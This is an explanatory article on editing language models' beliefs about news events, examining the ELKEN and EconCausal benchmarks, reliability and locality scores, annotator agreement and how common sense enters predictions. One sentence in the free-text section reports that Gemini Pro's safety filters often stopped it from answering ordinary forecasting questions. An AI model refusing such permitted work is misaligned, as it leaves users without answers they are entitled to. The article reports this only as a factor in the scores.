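# How well language models infer the consequences of news events, and how common sense bears on editing their beliefs

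## Events, consequences and belief editing: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until the predictions are good. After training, the model does not learn of new events on its own. If a footballer changes clubs after the training text ends, the model will keep naming the old club unless someone gives it the new information. The field concerned with supplying such information and checking what else changes as a result is called knowledge editing, model editing or belief editing.

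Much of the field has dealt with single facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). News usually reports events, and one event changes many things, some certainly and others only probably. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ELKEN benchmark, illustrates the difference with an invented transfer in which Messi leaves Inter Miami, the American club he captains, for Inter Milan, which plays in Serie A, the top Italian league. An *event edit* is a sentence describing such an event, given to a model so that its later answers take the event into account.

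### What follows from a transfer

Anyone who understands the sentence about Messi's transfer knows his new club, because transferring to a club means becoming its player.

To infer his new league, the model needs one more fact, that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. The event edit does not contain that fact, so the model has to supply it from its training and combine it with the transfer, a step that researchers call multi-hop reasoning. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) also uses Messi's team as an example, and adds his country of residence to the facts that might change with it. His residence is a little less certain than his league, because footballers usually live near where they train, but a transfer doesn't guarantee it.

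The captaincy of Inter Miami is a more unusual case. A club's captain is one of its players, so Messi can no longer be captain, but the sentence doesn't indicate who succeeds him. The right answer is therefore "unknown". A model has failed to infer the consequence if it still names Messi, and it is guessing if it names one of his former teammates.

Inter Milan's ticket revenue will probably rise. A likely but uncertain consequence like this one is a *tendency*, and the judgment that something will rise, fall or stay the same, with no figure attached, is a *directional prediction*. Peng and colleagues name two premises behind the inference: Messi is a superstar, and he will draw more fans to the matches. The inference also requires that people will pay to watch a famous player, that Messi is fit and will appear at home, that the stadium has empty seats or the club is free to raise its prices,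 and that nothing else lowers revenue at the same time. Some of these premises are specific, such as the fact of Messi's fame or the guess about empty seats. Connecting them to revenue requires *common sense*, the unstated general knowledge of how people, things and institutions usually behave.

Now add one fact. Suppose that on the day of the transfer the league orders Inter Milan to play the whole season's home matches without spectators. Ticket revenue will fall, and steeply, although everything about Messi's fame remains true. His club, his league and the vacant captaincy stay exactly as they were. An inference that is good on the information available, but that further information can overturn, is called defeasible. Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, put the idea in symbols. Let CS(C → E) be the strength, between 0 and 1, with which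 a cause C leads to an effect E. An added fact A that strengthens the link is a supporter, and an added fact D that weakens it is a defeater:

CS(C with A → E) > CS(C → E) > CS(C with D → E)

If every home match were already sold out at fixed prices, that would be an ordinary defeater, because it would cancel the expected rise and leave revenue unchanged. The closed gates make revenue fall instead. A directional prediction can record that fall, which a scale from 0 to 1 for "revenue rises" cannot.

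Tests of this kind of inference predate today's language models. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), from 2011, has 1,000 questions, and the task in each is to pick which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or result of a third. In an example from *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012), a man loses his balance on a ladder, and the two options are that he falls off it or climbs up it, both of which are possible but not certain.

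### What it means to say that a model believes something

It is natural to say that a successfully edited model believes Messi plays in Milan. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, accepts this as loose talk that is more convenient than describing which text a model's weights dispose it to produce. But Shanahan holds that the word "belief" originally applies to a person who engages with the world, finds something out, and then speaks and acts differently. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) also grants that models may lack beliefs in the human sense. It looks for structure instead, checking whether a model's answers agree when a question is reworded and whether a change in one belief brings the right change in the beliefs it entails. The paper prefers "belief" to "knowledge", which suits the Messi example because the transfer is invented and nobody can know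 a falsehood.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that no single answer reveals exactly. To estimate a model's belief that ticket revenue will rise, one might ask it for a probability, then whether it would take a bet at given odds, then whether the club should hire more stewards. If a number inferred from some of these answers predicts the others, "belief" is a useful word for it. A single number can in principle encode any pattern of behaviour if the rule for reading it is complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder require simple rules, under which a higher number always makes the model more likely to choose the action that fits the belief.

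*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) asks for more than consistent answers when an experimenter has implanted a belief in a model. It calls its standard belief depth, which has three parts. The model should use the belief in tasks that touch on it only indirectly, such as writing a preview of the Serie A season. It should keep to the belief when challenged, for example by a questioner who insists that Messi never left Miami. And the patterns of activity inside the model when it processes the claim should resemble those for true statements.

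To say that a model believes Messi has moved is to say that assuming it believes this is a good way to predict what it will do across many different prompts. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) raises two problems that remain under this definition. The first is that a model learns from the writing of many people who disagree, so it may be less like one person with opinions than like an actor who can play many people, and it is then unclear whose belief an edit changes. The second matters especially for tendencies. A model can be 80 per cent confident that revenue will rise in two ways: it can produce the answer "rise" with a probability of 0.8, or it can produce, with a probability of 1, a sentence stating that it is 80 per cent sure. An edit may change one of these without changing the other.

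### Three ways to change a belief

The simplest method is *in-context editing*, in which the experimenter puts the event edit into the prompt before the question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The edit stops having an effect when it is removed from the prompt. While it is there, the model can draw on both the edit and what it learned in training, and the two may conflict.

*Fine-tuning* is further training, here on text about the new information. It changes the weights, so the effect lasts after the text is no longer in the model's input. The text can be just the sentence about the transfer or, as with Slocum and colleagues, many invented articles and textbooks written as if the new claim were true. Ordinary fine-tuning does not target the specific weights that should change, and it does not by itself specify where the effects should stop.

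*Locate-then-edit* methods try to find a small set of weights that matter for a particular fact or judgment and change only those. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) established this approach in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. One of their examples is the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They first run a model on an unfinished sentence about where the tower stands and record its internal states. They run it again with noise added to the tower's name, so that the model tends to stop predicting "Seattle". Then they repeat the noisy run, each time restoring one internal state to its clean value, and see which restorations bring "Seattle" back. Those states show where to edit. Meng and colleagues treat a block of weights there as a lookup table, in which a code for the subject (a key) retrieves a code for what the model has learned about it (a value). They then rewrite the table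 so that the Space Needle's key leads to "Paris".

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write many methods of this family as variants of one problem. Find the change Δ to the selected weights W that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ is the key of a fact being edited, mᵢ is the value that would produce the new answer, and the kⱼ are keys for a sample of other knowledge. The left-hand sum shrinks as the edit stores the new facts more accurately, and the right-hand sum shrinks as the edit disturbs other knowledge less. The balance between them is set by λ. The method needs a key and a value, which are easy to identify for "Messi plays for Inter Milan" but much less obvious for a whole event with consequences for two clubs, a league and a box office.

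### Reliability and locality

Nearly every test of editing measures *reliability* and *locality*, which correspond to the two sums in that formula. A question is *in scope* if the edit should change its answer and *out of scope* if it should not. After the transfer, questions about Messi's club and Inter Milan's ticket revenue are in scope, while questions about his place of birth and the number of official languages in Canada are out of scope. Reliability is the share of in-scope questions that the edited model answers as expected. Locality, sometimes called specificity, is the share of out-of-scope questions whose answers stay the same after the edit.

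Neither figure is enough alone. An unedited model has perfect locality. If a model answers "Inter Milan" to every question about a footballer's club, it will give the intended answer for Messi but lose its correct answers for other players.

Locality, on this definition, compares a model's answers after an edit with its answers before it, not with the truth. If the model wrongly gave Buenos Aires as Messi's birthplace before the edit and still does afterwards, the edit has not reduced locality. Many tests instead compare the edited model's answers with fixed correct answers, and Liu and colleagues object to this. Such a test marks down a model that answers "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", although the difference has nothing to do with the edit. Liu and colleagues would directly measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

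A *ripple effect* is a change in one belief that follows from a change in another. Cohen and colleagues define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, alter or delete to reflect the world after the edit. One can at least begin to list that set when the facts are definite, but with tendencies somebody has to decide where it ends. For example, AC Milan plays in the same city as Messi's new club, and sensible people could disagree about whether his arrival there affects AC Milan's ticket sales. The same answer might therefore count towards reliability in one test and against locality in another.

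### Two roles for common sense

Common sense plays two roles in belief editing that are easy to confuse. In the ticket-revenue case, it is how a change in one belief spreads to another. The experimenter tells the model only about the transfer, and the model can infer the effect on ticket revenue from its general belief that famous players draw crowds. The edit doesn't change that general belief.

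But common sense can also be edited. Suppose a model judges it implausible that a star player would attract spectators to any club. Telling it about one more transfer will not help, because its general judgment needs correcting. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) study this kind of editing and explain how it differs from correcting an encyclopedic fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Common-sense questions often have no single right answer to substitute for a wrong one. An apple, for example, can plausibly be green, red or yellow, though not transparent. They therefore have the model judge whole statements, such as "soil absorbs oil", as plausible or not, and edit that judgment.

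A model that wrongly predicts flat ticket revenue after the transfer may not know about the transfer, may know about it but lack the general belief that stars draw crowds, or may have both and fail to combine them. Because the wrong answer is the same in each case, an experimenter can find the cause only by asking separately about the transfer and the general belief. Correcting the general belief should also change many more predictions than adding news of one transfer, since it applies to every club that signs a star.

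### Where the reference answers come from

A test marks a prediction right or wrong by comparing it with a *reference answer*, the answer counted as correct. The event edit supplies the reference answer for Messi's club, but the one for ticket revenue has to come from another source, and the possible sources measure different things.

One way to decide which consequences of an event are right is to ask people. Annotators read the event and the question, then judge which answer is right. Peng and colleagues use this method and tell annotators to accept a tendency if its probability is above 50 per cent. Agreement among annotators is good evidence of what people find plausible, which is close to what "common sense" means, but it is not evidence that the consequence would happen. The threshold also gives a consequence that is 51 per cent likely the same label as one that is 99 per cent likely.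 Hase and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of relying on human judgments with a newly discovered species that turns out to be a vertebrate, asking how much more or less likely it now is to be venomous. Most people lack the expertise to answer, experts may reasonably disagree, and if the judgments fall into two camps, a majority vote or an average represents neither of them well.

Forecasters' probabilities provide a finer measure. When forecasters revise the probability of an outcome after a piece of news, the revision has both a direction and a size, and researchers can compare it with a model's own revision. This comparison measures how closely the model resembles informed human opinion. The forecasters may have overreacted, or barely reacted because they had expected the news, and they may have seen other news in the same days. Even the eventual outcome does not show whether a revision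 was right, since after a sensible move from 30 to 40 per cent, the event is still more likely than not to fail to happen.

Using market prices avoids having to ask people for their opinions. Traders have money at stake, and the price after an announcement is recorded. But suppose Inter Milan's shares trade on an exchange and fall on the day Messi signs. A model that predicted higher ticket revenue could still be right, because the price reflects wages as well as tickets, and it moves on the difference between the news and what traders already expected. If the papers had been reporting the rumour for a month, the share price might not change even if the transfer fills the stadium. Prices show how the market moved around the time of the news, but it takes further argument to establish why it moved and how much of the move was due to the news.

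Published empirical findings come closest to answering the causal question itself. A study can estimate whether signing a star raised clubs' ticket revenue, lowered it or made no detectable difference by comparing clubs before and after a signing with similar clubs that signed nobody. The estimate is specific to the study's clubs, years and method, and the direction of the effect could differ in a league where every match sells out. Published studies are also the kind of text that developers train language models on, so a model that gives the right answer may have inferred it or may have learned it from the paper during training.

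## ELKEN: a test of what a model should believe after an event

Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Singapore Management University built ELKEN because they think it unnatural to edit one subject-relation-object triple at a time. That approach requires working out every fact an event changes before editing begins, and the resulting list can't include tendencies. ELKEN has 1,515 event edits, with 6,449 questions about facts and 10,150 about tendencies. None of the earlier editing benchmarks in their comparison has questions about tendencies.

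### The goal

Let f be the model before the edit and fₑ the model after an edit describing event e. Fₑ is the set of factual questions whose answers the event changes, Tₑ the set of tendency questions it affects, and Oₑ the set of questions it has nothing to do with. The edited model should satisfy:

fₑ(x) = yₑ if x is in Fₑ or Tₑ

fₑ(x) = f(x) if x is in Oₑ

Here yₑ is the reference answer after the event. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer to questions in scope (first line), and locality measures whether it keeps the old answer to questions out of scope (second line).

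The first line treats facts and tendencies alike, but the difference between them affects the scores considerably. If Messi moves to Inter Milan, the correct answer to "Which club does he play for?" must change, but the correct answer about Inter Milan's ticket revenue may not, because revenue may already have been rising. In that case, a model with no information about the transfer would also answer "rise" and be marked correct.

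### Where the questions come from

For the factual questions, Peng and colleagues picked 16 types of event, including deaths, divorces, election wins and player transfers, and wrote a template for each. Three of the paper's authors then listed the triples that each type of event definitely changes. For a transfer, these cover the player's club, league, coach, city and country of residence, and shirt number, with the new number recorded as "unknown". The team filled the templates with frequently mentioned people, countries and organisations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed unreasonable results such as a dead player changing clubs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in 2022, rewrote each filled template as a short piece of news. The final set has 841 events, 3,142 in-scope questions and 3,307 out-of-scope questions.

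Templates can't cover everything that a news event makes likely, so GPT-3.5 generated most of the material on tendencies. It wrote 674 more events, on topics from fashion to energy, and was instructed to make each one likely to affect its subject. It then wrote six in-scope and two out-of-scope questions for each of the 1,515 events, and gave every question three options and an answer. The questions could not mention the event, and two of the six in-scope questions had to concern something other than the event's subject. The example in the prompt is a peace deal that ends a long conflict in the Middle East. Its in-scope questions cover the region's stability, its economy, terrorism and the oil supply, and one of its out-of-scope questions is about the average temperature in Russia.

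Peng and colleagues checked 100 of these questions by hand and found about 85 per cent of the answers right. For the test set, which covers 844 of the events, they hired annotators to judge every question twice. The annotators marked GPT-3.5's answer right, wrong or unclear, using search engines when they didn't know. The two judgments agreed 95.6 per cent of the time. Careless marking would not produce that much agreement, since two people who each passed 85 per cent of the answers at random would agree only about 75 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). But both judgments started from the same proposed answer, so agreement was easier to reach than if the annotators had answered from scratch.

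Peng and colleagues removed the questions on which the judgments differed and those whose answers the annotators rejected. That left 3,968 in-scope and 940 out-of-scope tendency questions in the test set. At six in-scope and two out-of-scope questions per event, GPT-3.5 would have written about 5,064 and 1,688, so the filtering removed roughly a fifth of the in-scope questions and more than two-fifths of the out-of-scope ones. Some of the removed questions were near-duplicates, which the annotators were also told to reject. Still, GPT-3.5 seems to have been worse at naming something a news event does not affect than something it does.

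A question passed the filtering only if the annotators accepted the answer GPT-3.5 had written for it. The test therefore excludes any questions they thought GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly when writing them, and these presumably included some of the hardest.

### Scores with the event in the prompt

In the most favourable condition, Peng and colleagues put the right event in the prompt, told the model to assume it had happened, and asked for a single-letter answer. They ran three open models, GPT-J (6 billion weights), TULU 2 and Mistral 7B (about 7 billion each), as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. They also fine-tuned the open models. The table gives the results on the multiple-choice tendency questions, in per cent. The "if independent" column is calculated from their figures, and the rest are their own.

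| Model | Fine-tuned: questions right | In context: questions right | In context: events with every question right | The same, if errors were independent | In context: out-of-scope answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 41.3 | 49.6 | 7.5 | 4 | 41.6 |
| TULU 2 | 53.9 | 75.9 | 34.1 | 27 | 39.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4 | 88.0 | 60.1 | 55 | 35.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 91.6 | 71.6 | 66 | 41.9 |
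| GPT-4 | – | 89.3 | 66.4 | 59 | 49.8 |
| Gemini Pro | – | 75.2 | 41.9 | 26 | 40.6 |

GPT-4 answered 89.3 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 91.6 per cent. The baseline for guessing is probably higher than the 33 per cent expected with three options. In the worked example that GPT-3.5 followed, none of the six in-scope answers is "no significant effect". If the other questions follow this pattern, a model can discard that option, guess between the other two and score about 50 per cent, which is about what GPT-J scored. Peng and colleagues don't report how often each option is correct.

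GPT-3.5's small lead over GPT-4 is somewhat suspect. GPT-4 is ahead by 73.5 per cent to 63.1 on the factual questions, whose answers come from Wikidata. GPT-3.5 is ahead overall only on the multiple-choice tendency questions, and it wrote those questions, along with their options and answers.

Outside an experiment, nobody tells a model which recent event a question is about. Peng and colleagues therefore tested retrieval, in which a search program looks through all the stored events and adds the best match to the prompt. GPT-4's score fell to 80.6 per cent when the program searched by meaning and to 71.8 per cent when it searched by shared words. The questions deliberately don't mention the event, so a search for shared words has few to match. For instance, a question about the global oil market need not share any words with the report of a peace deal.

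### Single questions and whole events

The scores so far count each question separately. Peng and colleagues also score by event, counting an event as a success only if the model answers every in-scope question about it correctly. GPT-4's score drops from 89.3 per cent by question to 66.4 per cent by event. They take such drops as a sign that models have trouble recognising how far an event's effects extend.

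Most of the drop is arithmetic. The test has 3,968 in-scope tendency questions for 844 events, or about 4.7 per event. If GPT-4's errors fell on questions at random, with no connection between one error and the next, the chance of a clean sheet on an average event would be

0.893^4.7 ≈ 0.59

or 59 per cent. The actual figure is higher. GPT-4 did better on whole events than a model with the same question-level score and scattered errors would do. The same holds for the other five models, most clearly for Gemini Pro, with 41.9 per cent against an expected 26. Events with fewer questions than average are easier to clear, and allowing for that would raise the expected figures slightly, though for GPT-4 by nowhere near seven points.

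So errors cluster by event. A model that misreads an event, or meets one whose consequences are unclear, tends to get several questions about it wrong, while it gets other events entirely right. Peng and colleagues instead describe a model that understands the centre of an event and makes mistakes towards the edges. Event-level scoring is still useful for knowing how often a model can be trusted on everything about an event (for GPT-4, two events in three). It is a poor way to compare tests, because the score automatically falls as the number of questions per event rises.

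### What the event adds to the score

After fine-tuning, GPT-J answered 41.3 per cent of the tendency questions correctly, against 49.6 per cent with the event in the prompt. The corresponding figures were 53.9 and 75.9 per cent for TULU 2, and 65.4 and 88.0 per cent for Mistral 7B. Peng and colleagues used a basic training method, running three passes over the sentences describing the test events, adjusting all the weights, and including no practice questions. The results might suggest that fine-tuning provides a good part of the benefit of putting the event in the prompt.

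The factual questions make that hard to believe, because the same fine-tuned models scored 2.3, 4.7 and 4.1 per cent on them. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, tested three other models of similar size on ELKEN's factual questions before any editing, and those models scored 5.9, 7.1 and 9.0 per cent. The comparison is rough because the models and graders differ, but it gives no sign that Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning taught the models anything they could use. If a model can't name the club a player has just joined, it is presumably not using the transfer to predict ticket sales.

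The fine-tuned models also gave the same answers as before to 99.3, 100 and 100 per cent of the out-of-scope tendency questions. Together, these results suggest that the fine-tuned scores are close to what the models would have scored with no event at all. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports that no-event score, though it is the one readers most need. The appendix argues that because the events are invented, a model cannot have known the new answers beforehand, so a correct answer must come from the edit. This is sound for facts, as Ren and colleagues' low starting figures confirm, but not for tendencies, because someone who has heard of no peace deal can still guess that the Middle East's economy will grow.

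If the fine-tuned scores are a fair proxy, having the event in the prompt adds about 23 points to Mistral 7B's score, 22 to TULU 2's and 8 to GPT-J's. These gains are real but much smaller than a score of 88 per cent suggests.

The same may be true of GPT-4. SERAC, one of the methods compared, uses a small classifier to decide whether a question needs a stored event. If not, the model answers unaided. The classifier for tendency questions was right only 55 per cent of the time, yet GPT-4 scored 81.4 per cent with SERAC, slightly more than with the search by meaning, which always supplies an event. GPT-4 may therefore have answered many questions correctly without seeing an event. We can't tell from the 55 per cent figure how often the classifier left out an event that mattered, and only a run without events would settle the question. A fine-tuned model might, after all, absorb the general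 sense of an event without being able to name the new club. Later work, notably *New News* (2025), studies the gap between reading news in a prompt and learning it through training.

### Answers in the models' own words

Peng and colleagues also asked the tendency questions without answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. GPT-4 then marked each answer from 1 to 5 for correctness (whether its direction matched the reference answer), coherence and comprehensiveness. It also gave each answer an overall mark, which could not exceed 3 if the correctness mark was 3 or lower. The published percentages count only marks of 5.

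By that strict standard, GPT-4 got the direction right in 71.7 per cent of its answers and GPT-3.5 in 69.8 per cent, both well below their multiple-choice scores. Counting a 4 for correctness as well generally narrows the gap between the formats to within 10 points. The explanations were often weaker than the predictions, so a model could correctly say that a club's revenue would rise but say little about why. GPT-3.5 got full marks for comprehensiveness on only 22.7 per cent of its answers, and Mistral 7B on 26.2 per cent. GPT-4 got them on 76.8 per cent, but it was grading its own answers. Gemini Pro got full marks for correctness on 38.9 per cent, mainly because its safety filters often stopped it from answering.

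To check GPT-4's marking, one of the authors re-marked 120 answers, half written by Mistral 7B and half by GPT-4. The two sets of overall marks had a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the same ordering. GPT-4's marks were slightly higher, averaging 4.34 against the author's 4.15. Peng and colleagues don't break that difference down by model, so it is unclear whether it was larger for GPT-4's own answers.

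The strangest result of this part, which the paper does not discuss, is that putting the event in the prompt makes little difference to correctness, although it gave a large advantage in the multiple-choice format. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B got full marks for correctness on 60.1 per cent of its answers, and the same model with the event in its prompt got them on 62.3 per cent. The figures are 39.1 and 41.5 for GPT-J, and 55.9 and 55.4 for TULU 2. Perhaps the fine-tuned models could draw on the events when they had space to write. Given how they did on the facts, it seems likelier that a fluent answer from general knowledge is often broadly right whether or not the model knows about the event. The two conditions may also have produced answers that differed in length or hedging, and GPT-4 may have favoured one style. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B got full marks for comprehensiveness on 52.2 per cent of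 its answers, twice as often as with the event in its prompt, which is hard to explain by anything it had learned about the news.

### Questions the event should not touch

When the prompt included the event, the models repeated their earlier answers to the out-of-scope tendency questions only 35.6 to 49.8 per cent of the time. This appears to be a serious failing, since a model told about a peace deal, for example, often changes its answers to unrelated questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that events have such broad effects that models struggle to determine where those effects end.

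At least some of the locality failures may come from how the out-of-scope questions were written. GPT-3.5 was instructed to write questions whose correct answer would always be "no significant change". One question is about the average temperature in Russia. A model given only this question has good reason to answer "increase", because the climate is warming. If the model is first given the report of a peace deal, it may treat the question as one about the deal's effects and answer "no significant change". Both answers are sensible, but the change from one to the other counts as a failure of locality.

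Peng and colleagues don't report which answers changed or in what direction, so the size of this effect is unknown. A cleaner comparison would put a different irrelevant event in the "before" prompt too, so that the model read the question the same way both times. The explanation also can't account for every changed answer. After in-context editing, GPT-4 kept 56.9 per cent of its answers to unrelated factual questions and GPT-J kept 29.1 per cent, but a question about, say, a politician's place of birth can't be read in those two ways.

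### Tougher than what?

The Russian temperature question is ambiguous because "How will X change?" can mean "What will happen to X?" or "What will this event do to X?" The in-scope questions share this ambiguity, and one of Peng and colleagues' examples shows how much it can matter. In the example, Nikki Haley has defeated Joe Biden in the latest American election. When the question is about trends in US immigration policy, the expected answer is that policy may become tougher, possibly with stricter border control and enforcement. This inference relies on two premises, that Haley is a Republican and that Republicans typically favour tough immigration policies. Peng and colleagues call this common sense, citing Gupta and colleagues' work on editing common-sense judgments, though ELKEN edits only events.

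This is a reasonable answer, but whether it is right depends on the comparison. Immigration policy under Haley would probably be tougher than in a second Biden term, but it might well be milder than under some other Republican. Whether it would be tougher than the policy in force on election day depends on what Congress and the courts would allow, and on whether policy was already tightening under Biden. Someone could also use common sense to answer "no significant change", on the ground that new presidents promise more on immigration than they can get through Congress.

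The annotators count a tendency as right if its probability exceeds 50 per cent, but this rule is only useful once someone specifies which comparison the probability refers to. High agreement between annotators shows that most people pick the same comparison without thinking about it. The reference answer therefore reflects the usual reading, and a model marked wrong may have reasoned well from a different one.

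Even the factual answers in this example are questionable. Peng and colleagues expect the answer to where Haley lives to be "the White House" and the answer to where Biden works to be "unknown". But an American president who loses in November stays in office until January, so on the morning after the election Biden would still work in the White House and Haley would still live wherever she lived before.

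### Having a fact and using it

Some of the factual questions require background knowledge that the event does not supply, such as the fact that American presidents live in the White House. Peng and colleagues marked 393 questions of this kind and tested separately whether each model could recall the background. GPT-4 recalled it for 95.7 per cent of the questions but answered only 62.0 per cent correctly, so for at least a third of them it knew the background and still answered wrongly. GPT-3.5 recalled the background for 82.2 per cent and answered 23.3 per cent correctly. On factual questions that needed no background, the two models scored 79.5 and 76.0 per cent.

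Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to a failure of multi-hop reasoning, but the prompt may have made that reasoning unnecessarily hard. It required the models to reply with only a noun, so they had no space to work through the steps. It also instructed them to reply "unknown" if they did not know. GPT-3.5 seems to have given that reply too often, since it beat GPT-4 on the questions whose correct answer is "unknown" (67.8 per cent to 63.6) but did so badly on those that needed background.

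Letting a model reason before it answers does not clearly close the gap, at least in small models. Ren and colleagues used retrieval to supply events to Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary chat model, and to a model of the same size that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning model scored 51.5 per cent to the chat model's 43.6 when they dealt with one event at a time, but both scored 53.0 per cent when the whole collection of events was stored.

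The gap also appears in newer models and with a real event. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 unedited models on Vietnam's administrative reform of July 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. Official tables show where each old address now belongs, so the reference answers involve no guesswork. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, but 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 per cent of plain questions about old addresses. Adding a date after the reform to the question raised the share, in the best case to 100 per cent, so these models knew the new provinces but usually didn't answer with them alone unless the question pointed to the present.

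All of these results concern facts. Nobody ran the matching check on ELKEN's tendency questions, so the scores can't show whether a model lacks the general belief or has it but fails to apply it.

### Old models, invented events

Peng and colleagues collected their scores between December 2023 and February 2024, and every model they tested is now several generations old. Ren and colleagues came closest to rerunning the test, but they dropped the tendency questions because such predictions depend on factors beyond the event in the edit. That is true of tendencies in general, so it is an odd reason not to test them. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tendency questions on models from 2025 or 2026, so GPT-4's 89.3 per cent doesn't show what current models can do. A rerun in the multiple-choice format might not be very informative anyway, since GPT-3.5 had already passed 91 per cent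 and the annotators agreed on only 95.6 per cent of the answers.

Ren and colleagues add a test of locate-then-edit methods, which Peng and colleagues had left out as unsuited to whole events. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o split each event into triples, then edited those one after another. After the full sequence of edits, ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced, scored zero on two of the three models and 0.3 per cent on the third. The best weight-editing method, AlphaEdit, reached 14.2 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 53.0 per cent for retrieval.

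The comparison was somewhat uneven because the retrieval method got the full text, whereas splitting an event into triples can lose part of it. In one of the worked examples that Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints a chief executive. The answer supplied with the example has one triple for the founding and one for the appointment, and neither mentions Bergen. Still, occasional lost details would not explain a score of zero.

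ELKEN's events are all invented, which keeps their answers out of the models' training text. However, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* that false edits clash with everything else a model has learned, so a failure may reflect the clash rather than the editing method. For example, if an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, it is hard to say who might win the European football championship. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on edits to similarly entrenched facts, it correctly answered only 17.9 per cent of questions about related facts.

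The objection is weaker against ELKEN than against benchmarks that replace one fact with another without explaining the change. A transfer explains why a footballer has a new club, and it doesn't contradict anything else about the world. But an invented event can become false as time passes. Haley's victory over Biden was still possible when Peng and colleagues ran their tests. A model trained since then has read about the actual election, so the same sentence is now a false claim about the past. Zheng and colleagues set their invented events between 2030 and 2035 to delay this problem. They also include questions about downstream trends, such as an event's effects on economic activity or social behaviour.

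## EconCausal: predicting whether an economic effect is positive, negative or absent

The annotators who checked ELKEN's answers judged what was likely, and many of its questions did not specify what a change should be measured against. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) instead takes its reference answers from published studies in economics and finance, which have to specify their comparison.

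The latest version of EconCausal, from 2026, has 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers. Each finding has a cause, an outcome, the direction of the effect and a paragraph of context on where and when it occurred. The events are real, and the models are unedited. A model reads the context, the cause and the outcome, then predicts the direction of the effect by choosing one of four answers. "Positive" and "negative" mean the study found a statistically significant effect in that direction, one large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it. "None" means the study found no significant effect. "Mixed" means the effect differed between groups or between equally important analyses.

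### From papers to questions

Lee and colleagues began with 5,006 working papers that the US National Bureau of Economic Research issued between 1991 and 2025 and that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read each paper three times, each time listing its causal claims and the direction of each effect in its authors' preferred analysis. Lee and colleagues kept claims that appeared in at least two of the three readings and decided each claim's direction by majority vote.

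A model then summarised the setting of each paper in at most 100 words, covering the period, the place, the people or firms studied and the policy background. It adjusted the summary if a claim concerned a narrower setting. This step excluded purely theoretical papers. Three other models, from Google, xAI and Alibaba, scored every finding from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including whether the direction matched the main estimate and whether the context avoided revealing the answer. To be kept, a finding needed an average of at least 2 on every criterion and a total of at least 15 out of 18. This filter removed 27.3 per cent of the candidates.

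Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the paper, assessed 206 findings from before the filter and approved 83.5 per cent (172). Of the 157 findings that the filter kept, they approved 86.6 per cent (136). The filter discarded 49 findings, including 36 that the economists had approved and only 13 of the 34 that they had not approved. It did little to improve the data, which were already fairly good. On the direction of the effect, which matters most here, 97.6 per cent of the findings got at least 2 out of 3 from the economists.

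### One minimum-wage rise, three answers

The simplest of the three tasks presents a single finding. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the minimum wage rises from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour during a regional recession, and the model has to predict the effect on employment. Common sense supports more than one answer. Employers usually hire fewer people when wages go up, which suggests that employment will fall. But if low pay had made it hard to fill vacancies, a higher wage could bring in more staff.

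The figures match New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase. *Minimum Wages and Employment* (Card and Krueger, 1993) compared fast-food restaurants there with others in neighbouring Pennsylvania. Employment in the New Jersey restaurants rose by 13 per cent relative to those in Pennsylvania, so the answer on this evidence is "positive". Within New Jersey, employment rose at the restaurants that had to raise their pay, while those already paying more grew no faster than the ones in Pennsylvania.

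Neumark and Wascher, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, used payroll records to re-examine the same event and found a statistically significant 4.6 per cent fall in employment relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger (1998), in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, replied that the trends in those records depended on whether a restaurant reported weekly, fortnightly or monthly. After adjusting for this, they found that growth in hours worked did not differ between the two states.

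So economists have reported a rise, a fall and no difference after the same event, and the reference answer depends on which paper the question comes from. Few events get this much attention, and it is hard to know how many other answers in EconCausal would change if a second team studied the same event. Lee and colleagues are careful to describe the task as predicting what a study reported.

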